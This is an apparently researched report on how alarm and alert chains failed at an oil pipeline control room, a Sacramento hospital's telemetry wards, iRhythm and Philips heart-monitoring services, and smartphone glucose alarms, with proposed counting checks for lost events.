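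The case for filtering the alarms was much weaker after the first restart. Pumping oil into the line should have closed any gap left by column separation, but an hour of pumping had not. Checking for a leak would also have been easy by then, since the line was already stopped and Enbridge had staff in Marshall.

### Who finds pipeline leaks

The regional manager's belief that the public would report a rupture had some basis. *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), written for the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA (the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration), examined how companies detect leaks. According to *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems* (Frosch, 2012), which reported the main results shortly before the study was published, control rooms had identified 17% of leaks from hazardous liquid pipelines, 16% from gas transmission lines and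 less than 1% from the local pipes that supply homes and businesses. Members of the public were more likely than the companies' detection systems to identify spills. *Pipeline Leak Detection Systems Faulty, Report Says* (PI Process Instrumentation) reports that the same was true of the companies' own air patrols and ground crews, and dates the incidents to between January 2010 and July 2012.

INGAA (2013), which represents gas pipeline companies, disputed the work, saying that it and another trade group had found numerous flaws in the draft. The percentages also count leaks rather than gallons, and a slow seep may never pass a balance system's threshold, so control rooms could do better on large ruptures than 17% suggests. But an earlier NTSB study of 13 large accidents on liquid pipelines between 1992 and 2004 found that operators had been slow to recognise the leak in ten. All these figures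 describe equipment of Line 6B's time or older, so they are a poor guide to how well control rooms detect leaks now.

### What the rules and standards require

PHMSA issued new control room rules in December 2009, but their alarm provisions did not take effect until after the spill. The current text, *Control room management* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires each company to have a written alarm management plan. Every month, the company must identify safety-related points where false alarms have occurred or staff have suppressed alarms. At least once a year, it must check that operators have enough time to analyse alarms and react. The rule sets no maximum number of alarms.

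Two industry documents treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as acceptable in normal running: ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of industrial equipment users. ISA-18.2 puts the most an operator can manage at about two every ten minutes. More than ten in ten minutes usually counts as an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than a person can deal with them.

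The Line 6B operator noticed the leak alarm and reported it, so the number of alarms does not explain what went wrong. He did receive enough to count as a flood, with at least eleven in the five minutes after the rupture on just one of the four pipelines he was running, and Enbridge's system used the same sound for all of them. A limit on alarms per operator does not measure whether an analyst has interpreted an alarm correctly.

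The American Petroleum Institute's guidance on leak detection software, RP 1130, is more relevant to the problem. It allows for a support person who helps the operator interpret an alarm, and recommends evaluating each alarm individually instead of assuming that it has the same cause as earlier ones. Enbridge had a support person in this role but did not follow the recommendation to evaluate each alarm individually.

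Federal rules now partly cover intermediaries. Companies must define the roles and qualifications of anyone with authority to direct or overrule a controller. Since January 2018 they have also had to train controllers together with the people they work with, as the NTSB recommended after the spill. The training rule clearly covers an analyst like Enbridge's, but the rule on roles may not, because that analyst had great influence but no formal authority. Controllers must also follow a set procedure when handing over a shift, even a quiet one, because the next controller needs to know that nothing unusual happened (PHMSA, 2018).

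Enbridge added flow meters to Line 6B, doubled its emergency simulator sessions to two a year and barred staff from overriding approved procedures. It also told its analysts to state only whether an alarm was valid, which stops them from recommending a restart but gives them no way to say they cannot tell. A later compliance report from Enbridge (2018) has appendices on leak alarms and on temporary suspensions of the balance software.

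## Hospital heart alarms sent to nurses' phones, 2017 to 2018

Nurses at Kaiser Permanente's South Sacramento Medical Center in Sacramento, California, often did not know that a heart alarm had gone off, even though the software had logged its delivery to the phones in their pockets. Enbridge's operators, by contrast, had seen the leak alarms and explained them away. The hospital began using a new alarm system in August 2017, and nurses complained about the phones from the start. Inspectors enforcing federal hospital rules arrived on 27 November 2018. A nurse on one of the heart-monitoring wards missed an alarm 22 minutes before the inspectors began touring the ward.

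### From the patient to the nurse's pocket

The hospital had two telemetry units, wards where each patient wears a transmitter that continuously sends the heart's electrical signal to a central station. The units were on separate floors and had 24 beds each, for patients who had had a heart attack, a stroke or major surgery. The central station displayed the heart tracings and sounded an alarm when it detected a problem. It also passed the alarm to the middleware, which sent a text message over the hospital's wireless network to the phone of that patient's nurse. A red alert meant a life-threatening rhythm, a yellow alert a less dangerous one, and a blue alert a technical problem such as a low battery.

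If the nurse did not accept a red alert within 30 seconds, the middleware escalated it to the assistant nurse manager and, on shifts that had one, the charge nurse. The inspectors read staffing sheets for 34 days and found that on 22 of them, at least one shift had a single assistant nurse manager for both floors. These managers also took calls from other departments, went to meetings off the ward and sometimes moved patients around the hospital, all while carrying the phone. Nobody checked how often they answered escalated alerts. One nurse believed that an unanswered red alert would also reach a "buddy" nurse after 60 seconds, but under the hospital's policy buddies received only yellow and blue alerts.

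The same policy made the central station the primary alarm and the phones secondary. However, several years earlier the hospital had removed the technicians who watched the central screens. A nurse in a patient's room could be too far away to hear the station. The chief nurse acknowledged that the wards had relied on the phones as their primary alarm "for years".

The danger was well known. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, had issued an alert about alarms sent to pagers, *Failure of medical alarm systems using paging technology to notify clinical staff* (2004). In one case, staff were notified of a critical heart rhythm ten hours late. The department told its hospitals to assume they had no pagers when deciding where they needed staff to watch the monitors. It also required the sender of a page to confirm that somebody had received it and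 responded.

### Why the phones stayed silent

Kaiser replaced the middleware in 2017 because the old product was nearing the end of its life, but this hospital kept its phones. With the new software, a phone sounded an incoming alert only while it showed its home screen. Otherwise the alert waited in a queue until the nurse returned to the home screen by hand. Any key press took the phone off the home screen, and keys were easily bumped in a pocket. A call, a text message, an alarm already on display, or an old message that the nurse had not cleared had the same effect. The old system had not required nurses to return to the home screen, and the managers who introduced the new one had expected nurses to notice little change.

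The hospital made the queue longer by adding alerts for patients who got out of bed or pressed the call button. The manager responsible for the system said this brought "a lot more alarms than expected". One nurse described how a patient with frequent minor alarms could hold up another patient's critical alarm. Each uncleared message could keep the next from making a sound, however attentive the nurse was. This mechanical problem added to the one people usually discuss, in which too many alarms lead staff to stop paying attention.

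Managers tried two other settings and rejected both. One let alerts sound during a phone call, but doctors disliked the background noise. The other displayed the newest message first, even when it was the least important. Managers instead told nurses to keep returning to the home screen.

That instruction would not have been enough, because nurses also reported silent alerts on phones that were showing the home screen. The hospital's own checks supported these reports. In a test on 3 December 2018, an alert for a very slow heart rate reached a charge nurse's phone and appeared in its log without sound or vibration. The testers tried several times to reproduce this and could not. A nurse also said that calls and messages dropped out in some corner rooms. So there were probably at least two faults, and the obvious one made the other harder to find, because managers could attribute any missed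 alert to a nurse who had left the wrong screen open.

### The alarm of 27 November 2018

The patient was a 79-year-old woman who had come in with a stroke the day before and had an unstable heart rhythm. Just after 9:07 her heart rate fell to 39 beats a minute for six seconds. The system produced a red alert at 9:08. Her nurse was caring for someone else in a distant room and heard nothing. At 9:20 the nurse finished, woke her phone and found the alert, which she still had to accept. She went at once to the patient, who needed no emergency treatment.

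The middleware's log showed that the alert had reached four phones within 10 to 30 seconds: the nurse's, the charge nurse's, the assistant nurse manager's, and one that was not in use. Neither the charge nurse nor the assistant nurse manager had noticed it. Nobody knew about the alert for 12 minutes, although counting deliveries would have made it look like one of the most widely delivered warnings of the morning.

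The log's acknowledgement time, 10:38, was also misleading because it marked when the nurse accepted and removed the message, after she had shown it to her manager. Someone relying on the log alone could have concluded that the patient waited an hour and a half. The true delay was shorter, but it still exceeded what the hospital's medical director for quality said he expected, which was a response within several minutes at most, depending on the rhythm.

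Eight hours earlier, the same patient's heart had briefly stopped. That alert was accepted on a nurse's phone, but an assistant nurse manager's phone and an unassigned phone received it and registered no response. Escalating alerts to more phones of the same model was a weak backup because they could all be silent for the same reason. Managers and nurses also tended to be busy at the same times.

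On 28 November the hospital assigned a nurse to track each alarm and telephone colleagues who had not responded. At 11:21 that night, a patient's heart rate fell. The nurse responsible heard nothing until the tracking nurse called, and she woke her phone at 11:22. She did not hear another alert at 11:23 either. The hospital had taken 15 months to begin this check, which revealed silent alerts on its first day.

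### A death in June 2018

A 68-year-old man entered the hospital on 23 June 2018 with shortness of breath and signs of a heart attack. At 6:05 the next morning, the system sent his nurse an alert for a high heart rate. A second alert, for a more dangerous rate, followed 19 seconds later, and a third, for a fatal rhythm, came 56 seconds after that. Staff called a hospital-wide emergency at 6:09. The telemetry nurses, including his own, had started trying to revive him before the emergency team arrived at 6:10, but he died.

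Accounts differed on how promptly the nurse and others nearby had responded to the alerts, so the hospital reviewed the case as a possible preventable delay. Neither the hospital nor the inspectors established that a phone had failed to sound or that a faster response would have saved the patient. The inspectors said only that the unsafe equipment may have contributed to serious harm, including death. All three alerts came within 75 seconds, and about three minutes passed between the third alert and the emergency call. A silent phone could explain this delay, but so could the time a nurse needs to reach a patient, assess him and call for help.

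The review was still valuable because it identified most of what was wrong. It found that the phones were hard to use and unreliable, staff depended on them as the primary alarm, escalation could not be trusted, and nurses received too many alerts. Of these problems, the hospital then measured only the number of alerts. In September it stopped sending some bed-exit alarms to the phones and counted alerts again, but it did not count how many alerts nurses missed. In November the medical staff's leadership closed the case and recorded that it required no further action.

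### Why complaints did not lead to a repair

After a nurse reported a missed alert, an engineer would often generate an artificial alarm in a patient's room and follow it through to a phone. These tests repeatedly led to the conclusion that the system "worked as intended". That was partly true, but the tests were unhelpful because they favoured the conditions in which the phones worked best. Someone testing a phone is likely to be holding it with the right screen showing, waiting for the alert, while a nurse may be turning a patient with the phone in her pocket. The wards also sent a test message to each phone at the start of a shift, but this check had the same problem because staff had just cleared the phone's old messages.

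Clearing the phones also destroyed evidence, so a manager who looked into a missed alert later in the day could no longer find it on the device. Hospital managers told the inspectors that the phones could not keep activity logs. Kaiser's national director for mobile devices said that the phones could keep logs, and that these could show delays, but that staff usually left the feature off because it slowed the phones. Nobody had told him about the nurses' problems or asked for his help.

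Managers assumed that nurses were using the phones incorrectly and offered more training. The first round of training had been poor. The middleware vendor had trained only about five to seven people, mostly supervisors, and one nurse described her class as 30 minutes to an hour in which they "read a book and played with the phone". But in January 2018 Kaiser sent two nurses and two managers to an off-site simulation centre, and one of the nurses said that people failed to recognise alerts even there.

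When complaints became frequent, the hospital temporarily assigned a technician to watch the central screens. Complaints fell, managers decided it was safe to withdraw the technician, and the complaints returned. This happened two or three times. Managers misread the drop in complaints, which was evidence that the wards needed someone watching the screens.

The nurses' complaints about the alarm system also had to pass through intermediaries, and this process failed too. Nurses could report equipment problems on a union form that went to the ward's managers. The hospital received 44 such forms about the alarm system between January and August 2018, though the director in charge of the wards remembered 50 to 75 in three months. Managers were supposed to enter suspected safety incidents in a separate reporting system, which the risk department read. That department had received ten reports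 in 18 months and had "no idea" how many union forms there were. Its director said the problem "didn't trend" because ten was a small number. Nobody combined the two sets of reports, and neither included complaints made in conversation. When nurses raised the problem in their ward's quality group, two of its leaders steered the discussion to other projects because senior management was already dealing with the alarms.

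Requests from senior management also failed. The chief nurse asked Kaiser's regional office for new phones. It refused, saying all its hospitals needed the same equipment, but the 39 hospitals adopting the middleware already used several kinds of phone and pager. She also asked for permanent staff to watch the screens and was told, "you have successfully been able to work without one, so no." Yet the hospital's administrator told the inspectors that she herself had the authority and the money to buy 32 to 40 better phones, and the inspectors found no record that anyone had asked her.

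### Approved parts and an untested whole

Each company had accurately described the limits of its own product. The middleware vendor told the US Food and Drug Administration that its software was a secondary means of notification. Its quality checks covered the software but not the phones. According to its manual, the phone was not a medical device. It used an unlicensed radio band in which other equipment could interfere. In its contract, the vendor agreed to test the connection with a sample of phones but did not offer to analyse the risks at each hospital. The contract left the hospital responsible for verifying the information.

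Kaiser had tested the new arrangement in another city, but nobody tested it with the phones, layout and trained staff of these two wards before patients depended on it. The managers could not produce a risk analysis for the site. They told the inspectors that the phones were only a secondary alarm, but also that nurses routinely relied on them to learn of life-threatening conditions.

In February 2017, six months before the changeover, ECRI warned that using alarm software outside its intended purpose could delay alarms or affect their delivery. It gave reasons why hospitals do this, including tight budgets, unclear policies and not knowing what the regulator had cleared a product for. The Sacramento hospital had a clear policy that the central station was the primary alarm, but it had removed the people who watched the station.

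### How nurses respond to forwarded alarms

The Sacramento hospital did not record how quickly nurses responded to red alerts, so its response times can't be compared with those of other hospitals. Measurements elsewhere show that a low response rate can be less worrying than it looks.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, where each infant had a private room and critical alarms went to nurses' handheld devices. They measured responses with a small camera on the monitor that photographed the doorway every five seconds, rather than relying on a message log. Ten infants, chosen partly because they were likely to set off many alarms, produced 5,967 critical alarms in 99 days of monitoring, and the cameras captured 5,451 of them. A nurse was already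 in the room for a median of 34% of the alarms. When no nurse was there, one arrived within 90 seconds 26% of the time. The median response time was 55 seconds, counting only responses within those 90 seconds.

Most of these alarms ended before anyone could have walked down the corridor. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds. The median slow-heart alarm lasted 6 seconds, as long as the drop in the Sacramento patient's heart rate. Nurses told the researchers that they first looked at their handhelds and considered what they knew about the infant. The nurses were more likely to come for longer alarms. This looks like reasonable judgement, although footage from a camera pointed at a door can't show whether a nurse decided not to come or never noticed the alarm. At Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, response times averaged seven minutes for all bedside alarms but less than one minute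 for those that needed action, which also suggests that nurses are good at picking out the important ones.

They can do that only with alarms they notice, so phones may do more harm by losing alarms than by adding to the number a nurse has to judge. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, quotes a nurse at another Kaiser hospital who knew of at least six failures of the link between monitors and phones in the months after the hospital opened, one lasting several hours. The union was campaigning against a reported plan to remove the monitoring technicians there, so it had a reason to publicise the failures, but they resemble those the Sacramento nurses reported.

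In *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort* (2022), wearable sensors on surgical patients sent 78 alerts to an app that nurses used. The paper counts 58 of them as "actioned", but that includes 13 for which staff took no action, so the nurses acted on 45 of the 78 (58%). Ten of those 45 actions were reviews that found the patient well. The researchers also heard complaints about low staffing and sudden changes to the nurses' work.

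### How strong the evidence on alarm fatigue is

Hospitals produce too many alarms. In a Kenyan unit for newborns, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 493,577 alarms that lasted 30 seconds or less, 87% of the total. The American children's ward in *Utilizing Data and Alarm Champions to Enhance Alarm Management* (2024) had one alarm every three to four minutes for each clinician. That is about three times the acceptable rate under industrial guidelines for control-room operators, who can respond from their desks.

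Shah and Senapati (2026), in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, cite research in which only 10% to 20% of alarms needed intervention. They also report that an American accreditation body's database listed 98 serious alarm-related events from 2009 to 2012, 80 of them fatal, and that the Food and Drug Administration recorded 566 alarm-related deaths from 2005 to 2010. Both counts are old, and neither separates cases in which nurses had stopped paying attention from cases in which they had never received a warning.

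The evidence that frequent alarms slow nurses' responses is weaker than commonly believed. A 2016 review of research on hospital monitors found only two studies that linked high exposure to alarms with longer response times. The effect is probably real, but it is easy to blame for any missed alarm. At Sacramento, this explanation drew attention to the number of alerts and away from phones that made no sound.

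Shah and Senapati think telemetry's main technical weakness is that it depends on an alarm at the central station, which is missed if nobody is there. They recommend middleware that sends the most dangerous alarms to nurses' phones and escalates them after a set time. The Sacramento hospital had both features, but still had nobody at the central station. Shah and Senapati also propose backup staff and regular audits of response times, which the hospital lacked, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested all these measures together.

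### What has improved the response

The best evidence for carried devices comes from Shah and Senapati's comparison of one-way pagers with badges that let the technician and the nurse talk to each other. They report that the badges raised the share of alarms with a completed exchange from 19% to 100%. They tried the badges on four wards and then compared them with pagers, in random order, on a 68-bed heart unit. The median time to first contact was 0.5 minutes with a badge and 1.6 minutes with a pager. The lack of confirmation matters more than the extra minute, because for about four in five alarms sent by pager, the technician got no confirmation that the alarm had reached anyone.

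An alarm can also repeat until somebody deals with its cause. *Remote Monitoring of Sustained Low-Efficiency Dialysis (SLED) Machines in Intensive Care Unit* describes kidney machines whose alarms went to technicians' phones every minute for five minutes, then every five minutes until someone cleared the alarm on the machine itself, even if the phone message had been dismissed. Staff checked the monitoring system daily and visited the machines more often when the system was down for an upgrade. Repeating alarms would have been risky with Sacramento's phones, because more messages could have lengthened the queue, but having staff clear alarms at the bedside would have shown that somebody had reached the patient.

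Filtering can remove a large share of alarms. The Kenyan study cites earlier work in which a 15-second delay cut oxygen alarms by 70%, and by more than 85% when the hospital also lowered the alarm limit to 88%. One children's service reduced initial notifications by 68% over three and a half years, to 22 per monitored bed per day. The share of its nurses who felt able to respond quickly and appropriately rose from 32% to 76%, though this figure does not measure how fast they responded.

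Delaying alarms makes sense for readings that often return to normal on their own. Jacques, in *Approaches to Clinical Alarm Management*, says that hospitals should never delay alarms for life-threatening rhythms, and gives an example in which the alarm for a stopped heart goes to the nurse and the charge nurse at the same time. The Sacramento case shows how hard it can be to decide whether to delay an alarm. The slow heartbeat lasted six seconds, so a 15-second delay would have suppressed the alarm. That would have done no harm on that occasion, but the patient's heart had briefly stopped during the night.

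A cheaper approach is to remind nurses how to manage the monitors they have. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, put a laminated checklist beneath each monitor in one Istanbul intensive care unit for 15 days. Average response times fell from 35.5 to 30.1 seconds for medium-priority alarms and from 13 to 10 seconds for critical ones. Response times barely changed in three comparison units, but those units had no critical alarms during the observations, and the researchers did not assign units at random. The results also concern nurses working near the bedside, where it is easier to save a few seconds than in a ward that depends on phones.

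*From perception to response* (2026), a review of wearable monitoring on ordinary wards, describes studies that instead turned off automatic alerts and had nurses review each patient's trends at set times. Scheduled reviews cannot replace telemetry, because they cannot catch a heart that stops between reviews. But they do mean that nobody assumes a patient is well because no alert has reached their phone.

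The evidence on whether people who watch the central screens help is mixed. At one hospital, they intercepted 87% of 20,775 alerts in two months, sparing nurses thousands of interruptions. At a children's medical centre, adding a technician to call nurses about alarms did not detectably change how quickly the nurses responded. Technicians can also call nurses only about problems they notice. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory has published cases in which staff found a patient unresponsive and then discovered that nobody had started the monitoring or that the leads had come off.

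By October 2024 the Sacramento hospital had a technician at a central station watching the patients on heart and oxygen monitors. On the evening of the 10th, a woman with pneumonia and breathing failure moved from intensive care to one of the telemetry wards. Nine minutes after her oxygen alarm came on, someone silenced it, against hospital policy. Nothing prompted anyone to turn it back on, and it had been off for almost five hours when her oxygen level fell. The level was down to 84% by 2:36 the next morning and 20% by 2:54. The technician neither saw nor heard a warning, and called a nurse only when the patient's heart rate dropped, at about 3:18. She died at 3:27, having earlier declined chest compressions and electric shocks. Inspectors concluded that the silenced alarm had delayed her care and that the delay led to her death.

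## Wearable heart monitors whose recordings were not passed on

Physicians prescribe wearable heart monitors, often patches on the chest, to find out whether an irregular rhythm explains symptoms such as dizziness. The patient wears the monitor at home, with no nurse or central station nearby, and its warnings go to a monitoring company. If the company stops receiving or reading them, neither the patient nor the physician can easily tell. This happened to patients of two companies, iRhythm and Philips, for different reasons.

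### From the patch to the physician

iRhythm's Zio AT patch records the heart's electrical signal for up to 14 days. It picks out possible irregular rhythms automatically, and the patient can also press a button when symptoms occur. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (2024) describes how the patch sends these events by Bluetooth to a gateway, a separate transmitter that forwards them over the mobile phone network to iRhythm's servers. iRhythm's staff review them and contact the physician about rhythms that the physician has asked to hear about. Afterwards the patient returns the patch, and iRhythm analyses the whole recording for a final report.

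Philips runs a similar service called Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry. Philips tells patients in its guide that technicians review the data around the clock and may in some cases contact the physician.

The FDA had cleared the Zio AT only for patients outside critical care, because its reports came too slowly for life-threatening rhythms. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023), iRhythm still advertised "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients".

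### The Zio AT's limit on transmissions

The Zio AT transmits at most 100 patient-triggered events and 500 automatically detected ones. iRhythm's *Zio AT Clinical Reference Manual* attributes the limits to battery power, which has to last 14 days without any action by the patient. Once the device reaches either limit, it stops sending events of that kind. The patch keeps recording, but nobody sees the later events until the final report.

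A limit of 500 events in 14 days allows about 36 a day. A patient with 60 a day would reach it during the ninth day, and the device would not send the last 340 of 840 events. Patients with the most frequent irregular rhythms therefore lose their monitoring first. Because the limit applies regardless of severity, a week of minor episodes can use it up before a dangerous one occurs.

In its inspection record, the FDA (2022) counted 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes serious enough for a call to the physician that went unreported during wear because of the limit. Two of the patients died. One had ventricular tachycardia and ventricular fibrillation, fast rhythms that can stop the heart from pumping. The physician had asked to be notified of these rhythms immediately but heard about them eight days later. The other had complete heart block, in which electrical signals fail to reach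 the heart's lower chambers, and then the heart stopped. In a separate complaint, a patient lost consciousness during 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia, and the report came a week later.

A working transmission might not have saved either patient who died. Ventricular fibrillation can kill within minutes, probably before a technician could review the recording and reach a physician. The 32-minute episode may have left time for a call before it ended.

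The patients had no way of knowing that transmission had stopped. Their leaflet said that in normal use "the patch and gateway do not flash or make noise", and this did not change when a device reached its transmission limit. Physicians received a small alert on a report when a device was near or at its limit, but the instructions did not explain what the alert meant or how to respond.

iRhythm also reused circuit boards from returned gateways without checking that it had erased the previous patient's data. Its own investigation raised the possibility that old data could use up a new patient's allowance. The company had tested its manufacturing process only with new boards, so the tests could not have revealed the problem. It later concluded that the previous patient's heartbeat data would not remain on a reused board, and it promised to use only new boards until it had corrected the process.

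### Recordings held until registration was complete

Some recordings reached iRhythm's servers but went unread because the company's clinical staff could not open the data if a patient's registration was incomplete. FDA inspectors reviewed 39 such cases, including some in which physicians had asked to be notified immediately of life-threatening rhythms. In some cases, iRhythm had the patient's details and was waiting only for billing or insurance information.

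iRhythm had known about these delays since 2017. It replied that the registration details were a requirement for facilities that bill Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The FDA answered that this did not address the problem, since a device whose data nobody can read cannot do its job. A billing rule might justify delaying an invoice, but it is a weak reason for leaving a dangerous rhythm unread when the company already knows whose it is.

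### Whether a design limitation can be a fault

iRhythm maintained that the transmission cap was a "design limitation" and not a nonconformance, the regulatory term for a failure to meet requirements. It said it would add no visual cues to the device. It also said that it contacted healthcare providers when a patient approached the limit and offered to replace the patch.

The FDA replied that, by design, patients should rarely reach the limit. The complaints showed that patients were reaching it more often than expected, which made this a nonconformance. The FDA also objected that physicians needed to know about the limit beforehand to use the device properly.

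The FDA's argument is stronger. Limiting transmissions to save the battery may be reasonable, but a physician who knew about the cap could have chosen a different monitor for a patient with hundreds of episodes a day. A call near the limit is also least useful for such a patient, because someone with 200 automatically detected events a day would go from 400 to 500 in 12 hours, leaving little time to reach the physician's office and deliver a new patch.

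The 28 complaints cannot show how common the problem was, because neither FDA document gives the number of patients who reached the limit. There were probably more missed episodes than complaints, because a physician had to find a serious rhythm in a report and realise that iRhythm should have called about it earlier.

Even the two complaints about deaths reached the FDA late. iRhythm learned of both on 25 October 2021 and had 30 days to report them, but the FDA received the reports in September and December 2022. iRhythm then reviewed 999,328 complaints from more than three years and submitted 13 reports. The FDA found that the company had still left out two cases in which the limit had concealed a serious rhythm.

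iRhythm's system did generate a ticket when a gateway had been out of contact for 4 or 24 hours, which is a form of heartbeat. But the company had not evaluated these tickets as possible complaints because it did not consider them a problem.

### The Zio AT since the warning letter

In September 2022 iRhythm began a recall that changed the instructions but left the devices in use. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0183-2023*, a copy of the FDA's entry, lists the registration delay and the transmission limits as reasons. On 21 October 2024 the FDA cleared earlier modifications to the patch and gateway, including a move from 2G to the newer LTE mobile network. On 30 October it cleared design modifications and new labelling, which iRhythm (2024) planned to introduce in 2025. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, described the second clearance as a step towards resolving the warning letter.

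Physicians can now find out about the cap before prescribing the device, which answers one of the FDA's main objections, but the changes did not remove it. iRhythm's *Zio AT® Safety Information* still gives the limits of 100 and 500 and says that later automatically detected events are "no longer sent for review during wear".

According to MarketBeat (2026), the warning letter was still open at the end of April 2026, despite iRhythm's corrections and an outside review. The company was still selling the Zio AT that November. *What iRhythm Technologies (IRTC) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Lincoln, 2026) reports that iRhythm had postponed its application for the next model, the Zio MCT, until 2027. It had earlier planned to apply in 2025.

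Investors also sued iRhythm over its statements about the device's timeliness, accuracy and suitability for high-risk patients. The company agreed to pay $45 million while denying wrongdoing, and a judge gave preliminary approval in July 2026 and scheduled the final hearing for 5 November. *Notice of (I) Pendency of Class Action and Proposed Settlement*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, lists among iRhythm's defences that it had publicly disclosed the limits by November 2022. That may be a good defence against investors' claims, but the FDA's inspectors had counted complaints going back to 2019.

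The US Justice Department has also been investigating iRhythm. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), from the company's annual report, describes subpoenas in 2021 and 2023 about its products and a demand in December 2025 for information about the Zio AT and the company's claims for payment. None of these is a finding of wrongdoing.

### Philips's disabled analysis step

Some recordings that Philips received never reached a technician. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) traces this to a step called "Secondary Analysis", which was off in the software that sorted incoming events. This affected events received between July 2022 and July 2024. Some of them met the criteria for contacting the physician, including episodes of ventricular tachycardia, pauses in the heartbeat and heart block.

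The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. The agency's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths "related to this issue". These reports do not establish that an earlier review would have prevented the harm. They may also be incomplete, because a physician who never learned of a missed event had no reason to report it.

The FDA classifies the cause as "use error", a category it can still revise because the recall is open. Philips (2025) calls it a "software configuration issue" and says it found the problem "proactively" while monitoring its products after sale. Both could be right if someone at the monitoring service chose the wrong setting, but neither the FDA nor Philips explains who did so or why. Philips says the service is now working normally. Its description of "acting fast" applies at most to what it did after finding the fault,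 which had lasted two years.

The fault was hard to see from outside the service because it affected only some events, so technicians still had recordings to review and physicians still received reports. The cases were also spread across many customers. The FDA's record lists 41,282 customers and a quantity of about 130,000. If that quantity counts prescriptions, which seems likely because Philips offered to reprocess those, the average customer had about three affected patients in two years. Few physicians would have seen enough cases to suspect a pattern. The record also lists a single copy of the software, so one wrong setting could affect customers across the country.

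Physicians using Zio AT could at least find missed episodes in the final report, but Philips's fault could leave them out of the reports too. To correct this, Philips wrote to customers on 18 December 2024. A physician had to log in to a website, choose which patients' recordings to reprocess, and return for the results. Philips said it would not use its normal notification channels for urgent events found by reprocessing, and it left physicians to inform patients. The recordings were all more than four months old by then, so few could have shown an emergency that was still happening. But a patient with untreated heart block might still need a pacemaker, and finding out depended on the physician's office acting on the letter.

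### Counting events in and events reviewed

Both companies could have looked for missing events without waiting for someone to notice a particular one. For any stage of the alert chain, the calculation resembles Enbridge's check on the oil in its pipeline:

unaccounted events = events in − events reviewed − events rejected by a known rule − events still waiting

Suppose a monitoring company receives 10,000 events in a day. Technicians review 7,000, the software rejects 2,000 as electrical noise, and 200 are waiting. That leaves 800 unaccounted for, and a supervisor can start looking for them without knowing what went wrong.

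A count can reveal missing events only if it starts before the point where they are lost. At Philips, that meant comparing the number of events the server received with the number reviewed. The same comparison would have missed the Zio AT's cap, because the withheld events never reached the server and the two numbers could have matched. iRhythm needed to start from the number of events the patch had detected.

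| Fault | Events in | Events out | What the comparison would have exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zio AT transmission cap | Detected by the patch | Received by the server | Detected events keep rising after received events stop at 500 (or 100) |
| Zio AT registration delay | Received by the server | Available to clinical staff | Events waiting for days |
| Philips's disabled step | Received by the server | Reviewed by technicians | Events neither reviewed nor properly rejected |

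A patch could send its running total of detected events once a day, outside the cap, which should use little battery power. In the example of 60 events a day, the final totals would be 840 detected and 500 received. iRhythm could also have made this comparison without changing the device, because patients returned their patches with the full recording. The comparison would have come too late for those patients, but it would have given the company a rate of missed events, while the complaints gave only examples.

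Totals can balance even when patients are not being monitored. Events held up by the registration delay would have been counted as "still waiting", so iRhythm would also have needed to limit how long an event could wait. Philips's software might have counted unrouted events as rejected. In that case the company would have needed a separate count for each analysis step, because a step that normally handles events every day and suddenly handles none is easy to spot. Technicians would also have to review a sample of rejected events, since a bad rule can reject real ones.

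Small discrepancies are harder to interpret. Duplicate transmissions and poor signals will keep the figures from matching exactly, and a company that investigates every difference will soon face false alarms of its own. If it tolerates a 2% gap, a fault that loses 1% of events could continue for years. Even if the counts match, the physician may not have answered the phone.

A single test event would be a poor substitute for counting. It could have revealed Philips's fault if that type of event needed the disabled step. On a new Zio AT patch, however, the test would have gone through normally, leaving 499 automatic transmissions before the limit.

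## Glucose alarms that depend on a smartphone

Patients with a heart patch rely on a company to read their recordings, but many people with diabetes get alarms directly from their own phones. They wear a continuous glucose monitor, which tracks blood sugar through a small sensor under the skin. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low (hypoglycaemia), and a sleeping person may not notice. In February 2025 the FDA warned that some users had not received or had not heard alarms they thought they had set up. It said the missed alarms may have contributed to serious harm, including death.

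### From the sensor to a second phone

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells. A transmitter sends the readings by Bluetooth to an app on the user's phone, or to a dedicated receiver, and the app sounds an alarm when a reading passes a limit. The app creates this alarm on the phone, so it needs no internet connection. Developers call it a local notification.

Alerts pass through more steps to reach a parent in another room or another city. Dexcom, a large American maker of glucose monitors, has an app called Follow that shares readings with up to ten people, according to *Dexcom CEO apologizes for remote monitoring outage* (Crotti, 2019). The user's phone uploads the readings to Dexcom's servers, and the carer's phone gets its alerts over the internet, so either phone can be silent while the other works.

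| What goes wrong | Alarm on the user's phone | Alert on the carer's phone |
|---|---|---|
| The user's phone loses its internet connection | Works | Lost |
| The company's servers fail | Works | Lost |
| The user blocks the app's notifications | Lost | Works |
| The user's phone puts the app to sleep | Lost or late | Lost or late |
| The carer's phone is muted | Works | Arrives, perhaps silently |

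Dexcom did not promise carers the same reliability as users. MedTech Dive found that Dexcom told people in its user agreement to rely on the user's own device whenever the data service was down.

### Phone settings that silence an alarm

The FDA (2025) lists several ways a phone can stop an alarm. A user may never have given the app permission to send notifications. "Do not disturb" and "focus" modes mute notifications, and people turn them on and forget about them. A phone may also put an app into "deep sleep" if nobody has used it for a while. This could happen to a glucose app because someone whose blood sugar has been steady has little reason to open it.

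Connecting headphones or a car to the phone can change the volume of glucose alarms or stop them from reaching the user. For example, an alarm might play through earphones that the user has taken out.

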